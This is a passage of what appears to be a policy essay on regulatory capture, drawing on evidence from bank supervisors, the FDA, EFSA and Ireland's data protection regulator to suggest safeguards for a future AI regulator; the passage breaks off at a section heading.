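In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used pay records to study officials still in government. Federal law bars senior officials from contacting their old agency on an employer's behalf for a year after they leave, but the ban applies only to those whose basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. In 33 agencies, salaries bunched just below it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies were responding to the rule and gave up 7.4% of their potential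 pay to stay exempt from it.

The agencies with bunching tended to be those that elected officials supervised least. This is the most direct evidence that insulation and the revolving door go together, but it does not show that one causes the other. These agencies also have broad powers and deal with industries that pay well, so their staff may just have contacts that employers value more.

The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2013. Once the ban applied, SEC pay began to bunch below the threshold, and lawyers paid above it, whose outside prospects had worsened, brought more enforcement actions. The quid pro quo account predicts this result, but deHaan and colleagues mostly found the opposite at the same agency. Both findings may be right, since a lawyer can be tough in the cases they bring and still bring fewer of them.

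Newer work has not resolved the conflict. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang reported in 2025 that federal regulators who move through the revolving door issue more enforcement actions than those who don't and oversee more rules, and more complex ones, which is roughly what Zheng's theory would predict. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that the effect varies by agency.

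The danger seems greatest when a single official makes a decision about a possible future employer and outsiders cannot easily check it. An examiner at an AI regulator who judged whether a developer's safety tests were good enough would be in much the same position as a patent examiner. The AI regulator's examiner would have only a handful of likely employers, and people already move between AI developers and government.

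### The same banks under two supervisors

Most American banks hold a state charter. The state's banking department supervises them together with a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, state and federal teams have taken turns examining most of these banks, with one exam every 12 or 18 months, and both follow the same rules.

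*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2014) uses this rotation as a natural experiment. Comparing banks under strict supervisors with banks under lenient ones would normally mislead, because banks can choose their supervisor by changing their charter. Under the rotation, a preset schedule determines whether federal or state supervisors examine a bank next. If a bank's rating drops whenever the federal team arrives and recovers when the state team returns, a change in the bank's health is an unlikely explanation.

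Each examination ends with a rating from 1, the best, to 5, based on the bank's capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market swings. Only banks rated 1 or 2 take part in the rotation. Between 1996 and 2010, federal teams made 62% of the downgrades, although federal and state teams took turns. Federal teams also made 69% of the downgrades that left a bank rated 3 or worse, but only 45% of the upgrades. The average rating repeatedly worsened under federal examiners and partly recovered under state ones. Federal and state ratings differed most on management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

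Banks responded to the stricter supervisor by holding more capital and reporting more bad loans and lower profits in federal periods. Some of these changes began up to six months before the federal team was due, so banks seem to have been preparing for its arrival. If so, the real difference between the supervisors is probably larger than the difference in their ratings.

The evidence leans towards state supervisors having been too lenient rather than federal supervisors too harsh. Lending grew no more slowly when federal supervisors were in charge. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed, and a bank whose gap was one standard deviation larger was 40% more likely to end up on the regulators' list of problem banks. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these links do not prove that leniency caused the failures.

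The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), sent the four economists comments on an early draft. Two of the economists worked at regional Federal Reserve banks at the time, so Federal Reserve employees had helped to judge state supervisors. The fixed rotation makes bias in the comparison less likely, but it does not settle how to interpret the results.

### Why the state supervisors were softer

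Agarwal and colleagues considered three explanations: state supervisors might want to protect the local economy ("control"), they might lack the money and skill to find problems ("confusion"), or the banks might have captured them ("corruption"). To compare these explanations, the economists checked which features of a state or a bank went with a wider gap between a bank's state and federal ratings.

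| One standard deviation of | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment in the state | About 50% wider |
| Slower growth in house prices | About 20% wider |
| Fewer state examiners moving on to jobs in finance | About 25% wider |
| Less spending on training examiners | About 10% wider |
| A larger bank | About 30% wider |

The local economy mattered most. State supervisors were most lenient when jobs were scarce, which is also when banks are most likely to be in trouble. A downgrade can lead to a closure or a takeover by an out-of-state bank, which reduces local jobs and lending.

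A supervisor who is lenient because the state's people need work is not captured under Carpenter and Moss's definition. This looks more like Carrigan's account of offshore drilling, in which the regulator gave politicians and the public what they wanted. But the same difficulty arises here, because bankers can tell a governor that a strict examiner will lead to job losses, and no one can tell from the ratings whether the supervisor was responding to the unemployed or to the bankers.

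The revolving-door results are evidence against a trade in favours. States whose examiners more often moved on to jobs in finance were stricter, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that those states had better examiners. Leniency was also unrelated to the number of officials in a state with federal corruption convictions and to the state's integrity ranking. These are blunt measures, since a state can have honest officials and a powerful banking lobby. In the first draft, whose abstract they released in January 2012, Agarwal and colleagues had still named capture by the industry as a partial cause.

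The economists had less evidence on the effect of politics. Supervisors were more lenient in states where the legislature helped to control their budget, perhaps because banks put pressure on them through legislators, but the link disappeared once the economists took the other features into account. The federal agencies are better protected from politicians, since both fund their work without annual grants from Congress. But they also have other reasons to be strict. They oversee the whole country, so losing one state's bank matters less to them, and the FDIC has to cover insured deposits when a bank fails. The study therefore shows that supervisors further from local politics were stricter, but not how much of the difference comes from legal insulation.

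Electricity prices followed the reverse pattern and were somewhat lower where voters chose the commissioners. Both results can hold if the effect of closeness to voters depends on what voters want. A monopoly's customers want lower bills, which puts them in conflict with the company, but people in a town with a struggling bank may want the same thing as the bank. A state regulator could face similar pressure where an AI developer employs many people or pays much of the tax.

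### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the world's largest banks. It pays its costs out of its own income, so Congress does not set its budget, and no voter or politician can vote its staff out. Banks, however, elect some of its directors, who in 2009 included the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, although directors do not decide supervisory matters.

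In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why the bank's supervisors had done so little to head off the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and described a culture in which people deferred to the banks they supervised, were afraid to contradict their superiors, and weakened their findings to reach consensus. One supervisor told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

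Beim urged the New York Fed to hire people who would speak up. In October 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with bank compliance experience, and assigned her to the team supervising Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said that her superiors pressed her to soften the finding. The Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released parts of the recordings in 2014.

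On one recording, a senior supervisor calls a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander legal but shady. The team raised it with Goldman only gently, and afterwards a team member said they should not discourage the bank from disclosing such deals. This is an example of information dependence, since examiners who need a bank's cooperation have a reason not to annoy it.

The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds, without a trial. Her recordings cover only one team's meetings, so they cannot show how the whole institution behaved, but they match what Beim found two years before she arrived.

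James Kwak's idea of cultural capture explains how industry could capture regulators without bribes or job offers. In an essay on the financial crisis, he argues that regulators are more likely to accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, regard as having higher status, or know socially. Bankers had all of these advantages before 2008. Many supervisors had studied at the same universities, finance had great prestige, and even economists who had never worked for a bank widely believed that markets correct themselves. Protecting supervisors from dismissal does not reduce these influences.

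Kwak's account is hard to test. A supervisor who agrees with a banker may simply have heard a good argument. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if the industry acted deliberately, and it may not have. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, offer some statistical support for Kwak. Nearly one in three US banks has a director who used to work for a bank regulator or advise one. Those banks pass more of their risk on to the public safety net, and Lim and colleagues attribute this to bias among regulators rather than to deals. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) call research on the SEC's ordinary staff inconclusive and raise a related worry about its top officials, who may bring the industry's outlook with them.

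The finding that federal supervisors were tougher comes from the rotation, which covered mostly small banks. This may explain why the New York evidence seems to contradict it. In 1996 the average bank in the rotation had assets of $95 million if the FDIC shared its supervision and $160 million if the Federal Reserve did. A federal examiner has little reason to feel outranked by the manager of such a bank. At Goldman, the staff earned far more than the examiners and understood the deals better. Frontier AI developers look much more like Goldman in this respect, so the strictness that came with distance from local politics may not carry over to their regulators.

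### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars officials from certain jobs or contacts for a time after they leave. Congress imposed one on bank examiners in 2004, after the lead federal examiner of Riggs Bank in Washington, which had handled money for foreign dictators, took a job at the bank. *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, 2005) says that for a year after leaving, a senior examiner may not take paid work from a bank he or she has been responsible for. The Federal Reserve extended its restrictions to more examiners in November 2016 (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed Extends Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners*, 2016).

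Former officials can also be useful for what their friends know, and those friendships can easily outlast a one-year ban. An examiner left the New York Fed for Goldman in 2014 and obtained confidential documents from a former colleague still at the Fed. Goldman dismissed him and paid New York's state financial regulator $50 million.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues built a model from their pay data to estimate what different rules would do.

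| Change in policy | Leniency | Supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year ban | Up 1.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| Double the chance of catching lenient officials | Down 50% | Down 4.1% |

Longer bans achieve little in the model because officials can escape them by keeping their pay below the threshold. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff did the same after a 2007 law restricted their lobbying. For each point of leniency removed, better detection reduces recruitment by about 0.08%, compared with 0.26% for a longer ban. These are predictions from a model, and doubling the chance of catching leniency is much harder than lengthening a ban. But they suggest that an AI regulator should have a second reviewer check its decisions, and that any cooling-off rule should depend on the work an official did, as it does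 for bank examiners, rather than on salary.

Sheila Bair, who headed the FDIC during the financial crisis, went much further and called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, as PBS reported in 2014. The objection is that fewer talented people would apply. Regulators already struggle to keep staff. Of those who started in 1988, 88% were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. Even Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found the clearest evidence of favours to future employers, warn that their results alone do not justify a cooling-off period, because the hope of a better job may also make examiners work harder.

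### Rotation and fees

Federal agencies also limit how long a lead examiner can stay with one large bank, usually to about five years. Rotation should weaken the friendships and shared loyalties that worried Beim and Kwak. It does less to counter the influence of bankers' higher status, since the next examiner also earns less than they do. It also reduces expertise, and Agarwal and colleagues found that states with more experienced examiners were less lenient. Moving examiners between banks within the same specialism would be a sensible compromise.

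Rotating whole agencies is riskier than rotating individual examiners. Before the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors both covered the same bank in every cycle. When they began to alternate, banks received better ratings and held slightly less capital than similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Alternating saved paperwork, but it left each bank without a strict examiner half the time. Two AI regulators that took turns examining a developer could have the same problem, while joint examinations would involve the stricter one every time.

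Funding supervisors through fees creates a different risk, because a supervisor that needs a bank's fees may hesitate to upset it. State banking departments charge banks for supervision in proportion to their size, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge the same banks for examinations. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) investigates this conflict in banking. Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient to larger banks, which pay more in fees, but could not isolate the effect of fees because larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand.

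Funding a regulator through fees is most dangerous when firms can switch to another regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency for savings banks, was funded by fees from the institutions that chose its charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the agency in 2007, after its previous supervisors had become more critical of its lending. In 2008 Washington Mutual, which supplied more than a tenth of the agency's income, became the largest bank to fail in US history. Congressional investigators put much of the blame on delays caused by inconsistent oversight by the agency and the FDIC. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis.

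The imagined AI authority, funded by a levy on developers, would be safer than that agency if every developer had to pay and none could choose another regulator. It could still come to depend on its largest payers. A legislature could reduce this risk by fixing the authority's total budget in advance and dividing the bill among the developers, so that losing one would not reduce its funding.

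## How reputation shapes drug and food safety agencies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. The law gives it almost no insulation, since it is part of a cabinet department and the president can dismiss its commissioner at any time. Yet for much of the twentieth century it blocked drugs that wealthy companies badly wanted to sell, and politicians seldom stopped it, so something other than job security limited the industry's influence.

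### Audiences that can punish an agency

Daniel Carpenter, co-author of the strict test for capture, thinks the explanation is the agency's reputation. In *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2007), he argues that the FDA's power comes largely from what its audiences believe about it. Scientists and doctors look at the quality of its evidence, judges at whether it followed the law, and companies at whether it will carry out its threats.

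If an official approves a bad drug to please a company, people who read trial data for a living may expose the decision. Congress then becomes more willing to cut the agency's powers, judges trust it less, and good scientists go elsewhere. This risk can discourage such approvals even if voters have never heard of the drug.

A strong reputation also reduces an agency's work. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA*, Carpenter points out that companies abandon promising drugs halfway through testing because they expect the FDA to refuse them, and that the press rarely reports it. He also cites the FDA's history as evidence against the capture account, since the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the powers the agency gained.

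A weakness of reputation theory is that it can explain almost any decision after the fact. Researchers can explain a refusal as protecting the agency's reputation for safety and an approval as protecting its reputation for compassion. They can test the theory only if they first work out which audience poses the bigger threat to the agency's reputation.

### Thalidomide

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed it, kept asking for better evidence of safety despite pressure from the company. Doctors abroad then found that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug did more than any other event to convince Americans that the agency kept them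 safe.

The public learned of the refusal through a deliberate political leak. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former FDA employee's essay on Carpenter's book, recounts that a bill to strengthen the agency was failing in the Senate in 1962. The staff of its sponsor, Estes Kefauver, leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post, which published it in July. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August. By October Congress had passed the law, which required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

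The episode fits the theory, but it also shows that reputational pressure depends on somebody drawing attention to a decision, and that attention can be unfair. In 1937 a poisonous medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. Asterisk reports that newspapers paid little attention while most of the known victims were African-American men, and that public sympathy grew only after a report described the death of a young white girl.

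### Why a delay is safer than a mistake

If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and may appear on television. If it holds back a good one, some patients die who would have lived, but usually nobody can identify them. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website critical of the agency, argues that this makes the FDA too cautious. It adds that an approval error corrects itself once patients fall ill, while a wrongful refusal may never be discovered.

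Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, turned this into a mathematical model. The agency watches the harm that a drug does in trials, which builds up over time t as

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true danger and σz(t) is random noise. The longer the agency waits, the better it can estimate μ, though each extra month teaches it less than the one before. It should approve only once the benefit to it of approving exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

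In a simplified version with invented numbers, a drug has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The agency gains 10 from approving a safe drug and loses 30 in standing from approving a dangerous one. Approving now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so the drug passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose one more study would reveal whether the drug is dangerous, and the agency would lose 3 from complaints about the delay. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5, because the agency can refuse the drug if it proves dangerous. The agency will wait as long as it loses less than 0.2 × 30 = 6 from the delay.

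These are harms to the agency, not to patients. If delay harms patients far more than their complaints reflect, the agency will be too slow. When the people waiting organise, they push the agency to approve sooner. In the example, if patients raise the harm that delay does to the agency from 3 to 7, immediate approval becomes its better choice.

In the 1980s, people with AIDS, who had a fatal illness and no treatment, protested until the FDA gave some patients access to experimental drugs and accepted evidence that could be gathered faster. According to Asterisk, Carpenter regards these changes as a skilful response by the agency to a new audience, while in other histories the activists forced the FDA to make them.

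Press coverage also affects how quickly the FDA acts. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013), in *The effect of salient reputational threats on the pace of FDA enforcement*, studied how long two FDA divisions took to send warning letters to companies. Nearly all the criticism of the divisions was that they enforced too little. They acted faster when coverage became more critical and slowed down when it became more favourable.

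Carpenter's model also implies that capture is hard to identify. Even if every firm had the same political influence, companies that submit many drugs could expect quicker approvals, because the agency knows them better and is less uncertain about their work. The maker of the first drug for a disease could also expect faster approval than the maker of a later, better one, because the first drug relieves the pressure from patients. Critics could easily mistake either pattern for favouritism. A regulator that dealt with the same few AI developers every month would probably produce similar patterns without being captured.

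Familiarity can still mislead a regulator. Pharmaceutical Executive raised the case of Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. FDA officials regarded Merck as scientifically honest, which may have made them readier to approve the drug despite early warning signs. The FDA was then slow to act as evidence mounted that Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. The share of Americans who thought the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% by 2006, after the scandal.

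### Paying the FDA to work faster

Between 1980 and 1992, the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a new drug (Olson 2002, *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*). Companies and patient groups complained. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay the agency to review their applications, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. Since a revision in 1997, the usual target has been ten months, or six for drugs that matter most to patients, and the agency aims to meet it for 90% of applications. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001 (KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*).

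Much of the gain in review speed came from having more staff. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, examined 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of funding mattered much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. This is evidence against the crudest worry about fees, that a company can buy a quick approval, but it does not show that the decisions were good.

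Industry fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. A single company has limited leverage, because every applicant owes the fee and none can choose another American regulator. The industry as a whole has more, because Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, next in 2027, and FDA officials negotiate performance targets with industry representatives before each renewal. The officials also consult patients and consumer groups, but the companies supply the money, and losing it would force the agency to dismiss many of its reviewers.

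Carpenter would keep the revenue but call it a tax and stop tying it to the agency's performance targets, an idea he credits to Maurice Hinchey, a Democratic congressman. This seems right for the imagined AI authority too, because its levy would be riskier if developers could also negotiate how quickly it must approve their models.

### Approvals just before the deadline

A deadline may push reviewers to approve drugs that they would otherwise have examined for longer. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how Carpenter, the physician Jerry Avorn and a medical student, Evan James Zucker, collected the approval times of new drugs going back to 1950 and found that after 1992 approvals bunched in the last weeks before the deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times.

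| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker drops at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10% of drugs approved near a deadline were withdrawn. Withdrawals are rare, so the ranges are very wide, and the true increase could be small or very large.

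FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the journal, saying they could not reproduce the main results from the agency's own records. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used a larger sample in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* and again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suspect the problems arise at the end of a review, when officials should be settling the label's wording and the plan for managing known risks.

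Reviewers may also take longest over the drugs that are hardest to judge, and those drugs might have caused more problems regardless of the deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching similar drugs and using approvals from before 1992 for comparison, but they acknowledge the usual limits of a non-experimental study. They also acknowledge that the deadlines could do more good than harm overall, since patients get useful drugs sooner.

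Their explanation is that outsiders notice a missed deadline at once, while a poor decision may take years to show, if it ever does. According to Harvard Magazine, Carpenter thinks the main penalty for missing a deadline is the harm to the agency's reputation. Concern for reputation can therefore work against safety when an agency has a public target for speed but no equally visible measure of how carefully it makes decisions.

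The deadlines are not a clear case of capture, because people with AIDS wanted them as well as drug companies, and Congress adopted them openly. Carpenter and colleagues think patient groups, and perhaps the companies, suffered a loss they had not expected.

### Patients who side with the company

An agency's concern for its reputation protects the public best when its audiences disagree with the company, but patients who want a drug often side with the company. In 2016 the FDA considered eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that mostly affects boys. An outside expert committee found no substantial evidence that the drug worked, and the agency's own reviewers agreed. After intense pressure from patients and their families, Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, overruled the reviewers and approved it.

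According to Asterisk, many patient groups have become professional organisations that receive money from drug companies. Their members' hopes may be sincere, but the funding affects which hopes are heard. Carpenter and Moss's test would require evidence that the company caused the approval, and in this case the families' pressure may have been enough to win it. AI also has many keen customers. If a regulator held back a popular model, users who complained would be helping its developer, whether or not it had asked them to.

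### What happens when politicians stop caring

The FDA had no legal insulation to protect it when an administration decided to ignore its reputation. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of the agency, became health secretary in February 2025. In March his department forced out Peter Marks, who had led the FDA's work on vaccines and helped create the programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. Asterisk estimates that staff cuts removed 15% of the agency's employees, and describes political appointees overruling staff decisions.

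Not all the changes have favoured companies, and Asterisk reports that some drug makers are worried too. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for a flu vaccine, then reversed itself about a week later. But in June 2025 the agency had also announced vouchers that promise a decision within one to two months for drugs that its commissioner considers a national priority. Some of the companies that received them had also agreed with the White House to cut their prices. The vouchers again let companies seek favour through politicians, which the agency's reputation had largely prevented, and they shorten reviews far more than the 1992 law did.

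Critics of the FDA blame its mistakes for leaving it so exposed. Asterisk instead blames a wider loss of trust in experts, noting that the agency's public standing fell most sharply after one of its greatest successes, the rapid authorisation of COVID-19 vaccines. If that is right, good work alone cannot protect an agency once the public divides along party lines. An AI regulator that relied on its reputation would face the same danger, without the trust the FDA had built over decades.

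### A legally independent agency in Europe

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is nearly the opposite of the FDA. The European Union created it in 2002, after scandals over mad cow disease and contaminated animal feed, to give scientific advice free from political and commercial pressure. National governments cannot instruct its experts, and its money comes from public funds rather than industry fees. It cannot ban anything, because the European Commission and the member states make the decisions.

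*Organizational reputation and risk regulation* (Rimkutė, 2018) compares EFSA with France's food safety agency, ANSES, which works for French ministries. Both examined bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastic food packaging that scientists suspected of disturbing hormones. The agencies had similar expertise and faced the same uncertain evidence but disagreed. ANSES warned in 2011 of health effects even at low doses. In 2015 EFSA said the chemical posed no risk to consumers of any age at the levels they were exposed to.

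Rimkutė attributes the difference to the agencies' audiences. In France, campaigners, worried consumers and the health ministry all wanted protection, and almost every deputy who took part voted for a ban. ANSES mainly risked looking indifferent, so it asked whether the chemical could do harm and recommended caution. EFSA heard conflicting demands from companies, campaigners and governments, and none was strong enough to prevail. It mainly risked looking unscientific, so it spent almost three years weighing the studies and estimating how likely harm was at real doses.

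EFSA, the agency further from voters, reached the conclusion that the plastics industry wanted. That fits the concern that insulation makes capture easier, and French campaigners accused EFSA of being too close to industry. But Rimkutė did not test whether industry had captured EFSA or whether political insulation explained the result. Her study covers one chemical and two agencies, and draws on 13 interviews, documents and a public meeting she attended.

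Later events count against capture. In April 2023, after reviewing newer studies, EFSA cut the amount of the chemical it considered safe to eat each day by a factor of 20,000, despite industry objections. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) disagreed and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. The EU banned the chemical from most food packaging at the end of 2024. EFSA was just as insulated in 2023 as in 2015, so insulation cannot explain why its assessment changed, though the earlier one, which industry preferred, had stood for eight years.

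### The dispute over glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller, and Monsanto sold it as Roundup. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably causing cancer in humans. That October EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to do so.

The agencies disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. The cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while a pesticide regulator must also consider how much of it people are exposed to. But EFSA also disagreed about whether the substance could cause cancer. It had considered manufacturer-funded studies that the cancer agency did not have because the companies had never published them. Outsiders therefore could not check whether those studies justified EFSA's answer.

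Documents from American lawsuits then revealed that Monsanto staff had secretly written scientific papers defending the product and paid academics to put their names to them. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic had used such papers. Rimkutė (2020), in *Strategic silence or regulatory talk?*, compared how the regulators responded. EFSA and the EU's chemicals agency published four replies to their critics. EFSA said an internal investigation had found no improper influence on its assessment, and it released 6,000 pages of background documents. Its director, Bernhard Url, called some of the accusations part of "an orchestrated campaign".

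The US Environmental Protection Agency mostly said nothing in public about the accusations. It reviewed more studies and gave outsiders more time to comment, then reached much the same conclusion as EFSA. Rimkutė argues that a long-established agency can stay silent, while a young one whose role is still in dispute has to defend itself. She interviewed the officials under attack, so her interviews are better evidence of how the agencies protected their reputations than of whether the critics were right.

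A new regulator would therefore probably explain itself more, which would help outsiders check its work. But an agency can publish a great deal and still withhold important information. EFSA described its release of data on glyphosate as the fullest by any pesticide regulator. In March 2019, an EU court ruled that EFSA had wrongly refused to disclose parts of the cancer studies, because the public's interest in them outweighed protecting the companies' commercial secrets.

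Germany drafted the EU's first assessment, and BfR did much of the work. In January 2019 members of the European Parliament presented an analysis accusing the institute of copying from the manufacturers' application (Greens/EFA's *Glyphosate renewal rife with chemical industry influence*, 2019). In a press release answering earlier accusations of the same kind, BfR denied having copied the text without checking it and called the charge an attempt to undermine public scientific bodies (BfR's *Glyphosate assessment*).

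The copying shows that the institute relied on company information, though it does not prove that the institute's conclusion was wrong. Readers could not tell which sentences gave an official's judgment and which gave a company's. An AI regulator could easily copy from a developer's safety report in the same way, and requiring quotation marks around copied text would prevent most of the confusion.

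The argument was still going in July 2025, when BfR responded to an Italian-led experiment in which rats developed cancer after long exposure to fairly low doses of glyphosate. In *Animal study on glyphosate and cancer* (BfR, 2025), the institute called for a detailed analysis before anyone drew conclusions from the experiment.

### Who may sit on EFSA's panels

EFSA's scientific opinions come from panels of outside experts, most of whom work at universities and public institutes. Companies can therefore influence its advice without dealing with its staff, by funding the experts' research or hiring them as consultants. In May 2012 the chair of EFSA's management board resigned to take a senior job at the International Life Sciences Institute, a research body that food and chemical companies fund. That October the European Court of Auditors reported that none of the four agencies it had examined,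 including EFSA, managed conflicts of interest adequately.

EFSA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules, most substantially in 2017. An expert must now wait two years after working for a company in a panel's field before joining that panel, and no more than a quarter of the expert's research money may come from private business. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that defines conflicts more broadly than EFSA does, found financial conflicts among 59% of panel experts in 2013 and 46% in 2017, before the new rules had taken full effect. That suggests some improvement, but PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, still says that EFSA is not fully independent of industry.

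The auditors' report mattered because it came from a public body with access to EFSA's files, and because the European Parliament could respond to it by withholding approval of the agency's accounts. An outside auditor can therefore press an insulated regulator on its ties to industry without telling it what to conclude about any product.

### Making companies publish their studies

More than a million Europeans signed a petition in 2017 asking the EU to ban glyphosate and to change how it approves pesticides. The EU did not ban the weedkiller, but it passed a law in 2019 to open up the evidence. Since March 2021 the process has worked as follows:

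1. A company that commissions a safety study for a future application must register it with EFSA before the study starts.
2. When the company applies, EFSA publishes the studies, apart from details that the law allows to stay secret, such as some manufacturing methods.
3. Anyone may comment or point EFSA to other evidence.
4. In exceptional cases, the Commission can pay for a new study to check a disputed result.

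Registration may matter more than publication. If a company pays for five studies and submits only the three with favorable results, publishing those three will mislead readers. A register lets EFSA ask for the missing two, and an unexplained gap can delay the application. Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén reported in 2023 that companies had given American regulators 35 studies of how pesticides affect the developing brain but had not given nine of them to the European authorities. The register would not have included these nine, because it covers only new studies.

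The 2019 law came too late to cover the application to renew glyphosate's approval, but EFSA followed much of its spirit. Tiramani, an EFSA official, describes two public consultations in 2021 and the publication of the main findings on 6 July 2023, the day EFSA adopted them. EFSA reported no "critical areas of concern". In EU pesticide law, that term applies only when none of the proposed uses would meet the safety criteria, so a single acceptable use is enough to avoid it. EFSA also listed gaps in the data. The member states could not agree on a decision, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years.

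Critics gained access to the studies but did not get the outcome they wanted. Some of their objections go beyond secrecy, since companies still choose and pay the laboratories that test their products. Publication helps only if outsiders have the time and skill to read thousands of pages. Universities have many toxicologists who can do this, but many of the people able to judge tests of the most advanced AI models work for the developers.

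An AI law could still copy the register by requiring developers to declare safety tests before running them and to report the unfavourable results as well as the favourable ones. It would have to define a test carefully, since developers try out their models informally thousands of times a day.

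## Ireland's data protection regulator and the large technology firms

EU law protects Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) from politicians, much as it protects EFSA. Unlike EFSA, the DPC can order companies to change their practices and fine them hundreds of millions of euros. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. The GDPR requires every national regulator to act with complete independence and forbids it to take instructions from anyone. These rules give regulators formal independence, but the law does less to keep them at a distance from the companies they oversee.

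### Why Ireland leads

A company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the data protection regulator in the country where it has its main European office. This lead authority investigates on behalf of people throughout the EU, so the company doesn't have to deal with dozens of regulators. According to heise online's *Former meta-lobbyist becomes data protection officer*, Meta, Microsoft, Google and TikTok all have their EU headquarters in Ireland, partly because of low taxes. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is therefore the lead privacy regulator for several firms that now build advanced AI models, although the EU's own AI Office is responsible for supervising the models themselves.

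These firms' importance to Ireland can influence the DPC without any orders from ministers. Ten companies have paid more than half of the country's corporation tax in recent years, and American technology firms are among its biggest taxpayers. The government chooses the commissioners, and parliament approves the DPC's budget each year. The DPC's staff also know that the firms and their lawyers are among the best-paying employers for a privacy expert in Dublin. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, and the Irish government fought the order in court until it lost in 2024. The case shows the government's attitude rather than the DPC's, but the DPC's staff almost certainly knew about it.

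Making the DPC answer to Irish voters would probably not help. Suppose a strict decision is worth €1 to each of the EU's 450 million people, but costs Ireland €50 million in lost tax and wages because a company moves some work elsewhere. The EU as a whole gains far more than it loses, but Ireland's five million people gain about €5 million and lose €50 million, so a sensible Irish voter would oppose the decision. American state bank supervisors, who were most lenient when local jobs were scarce, may have faced a similar conflict.

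### The case that the DPC is too soft

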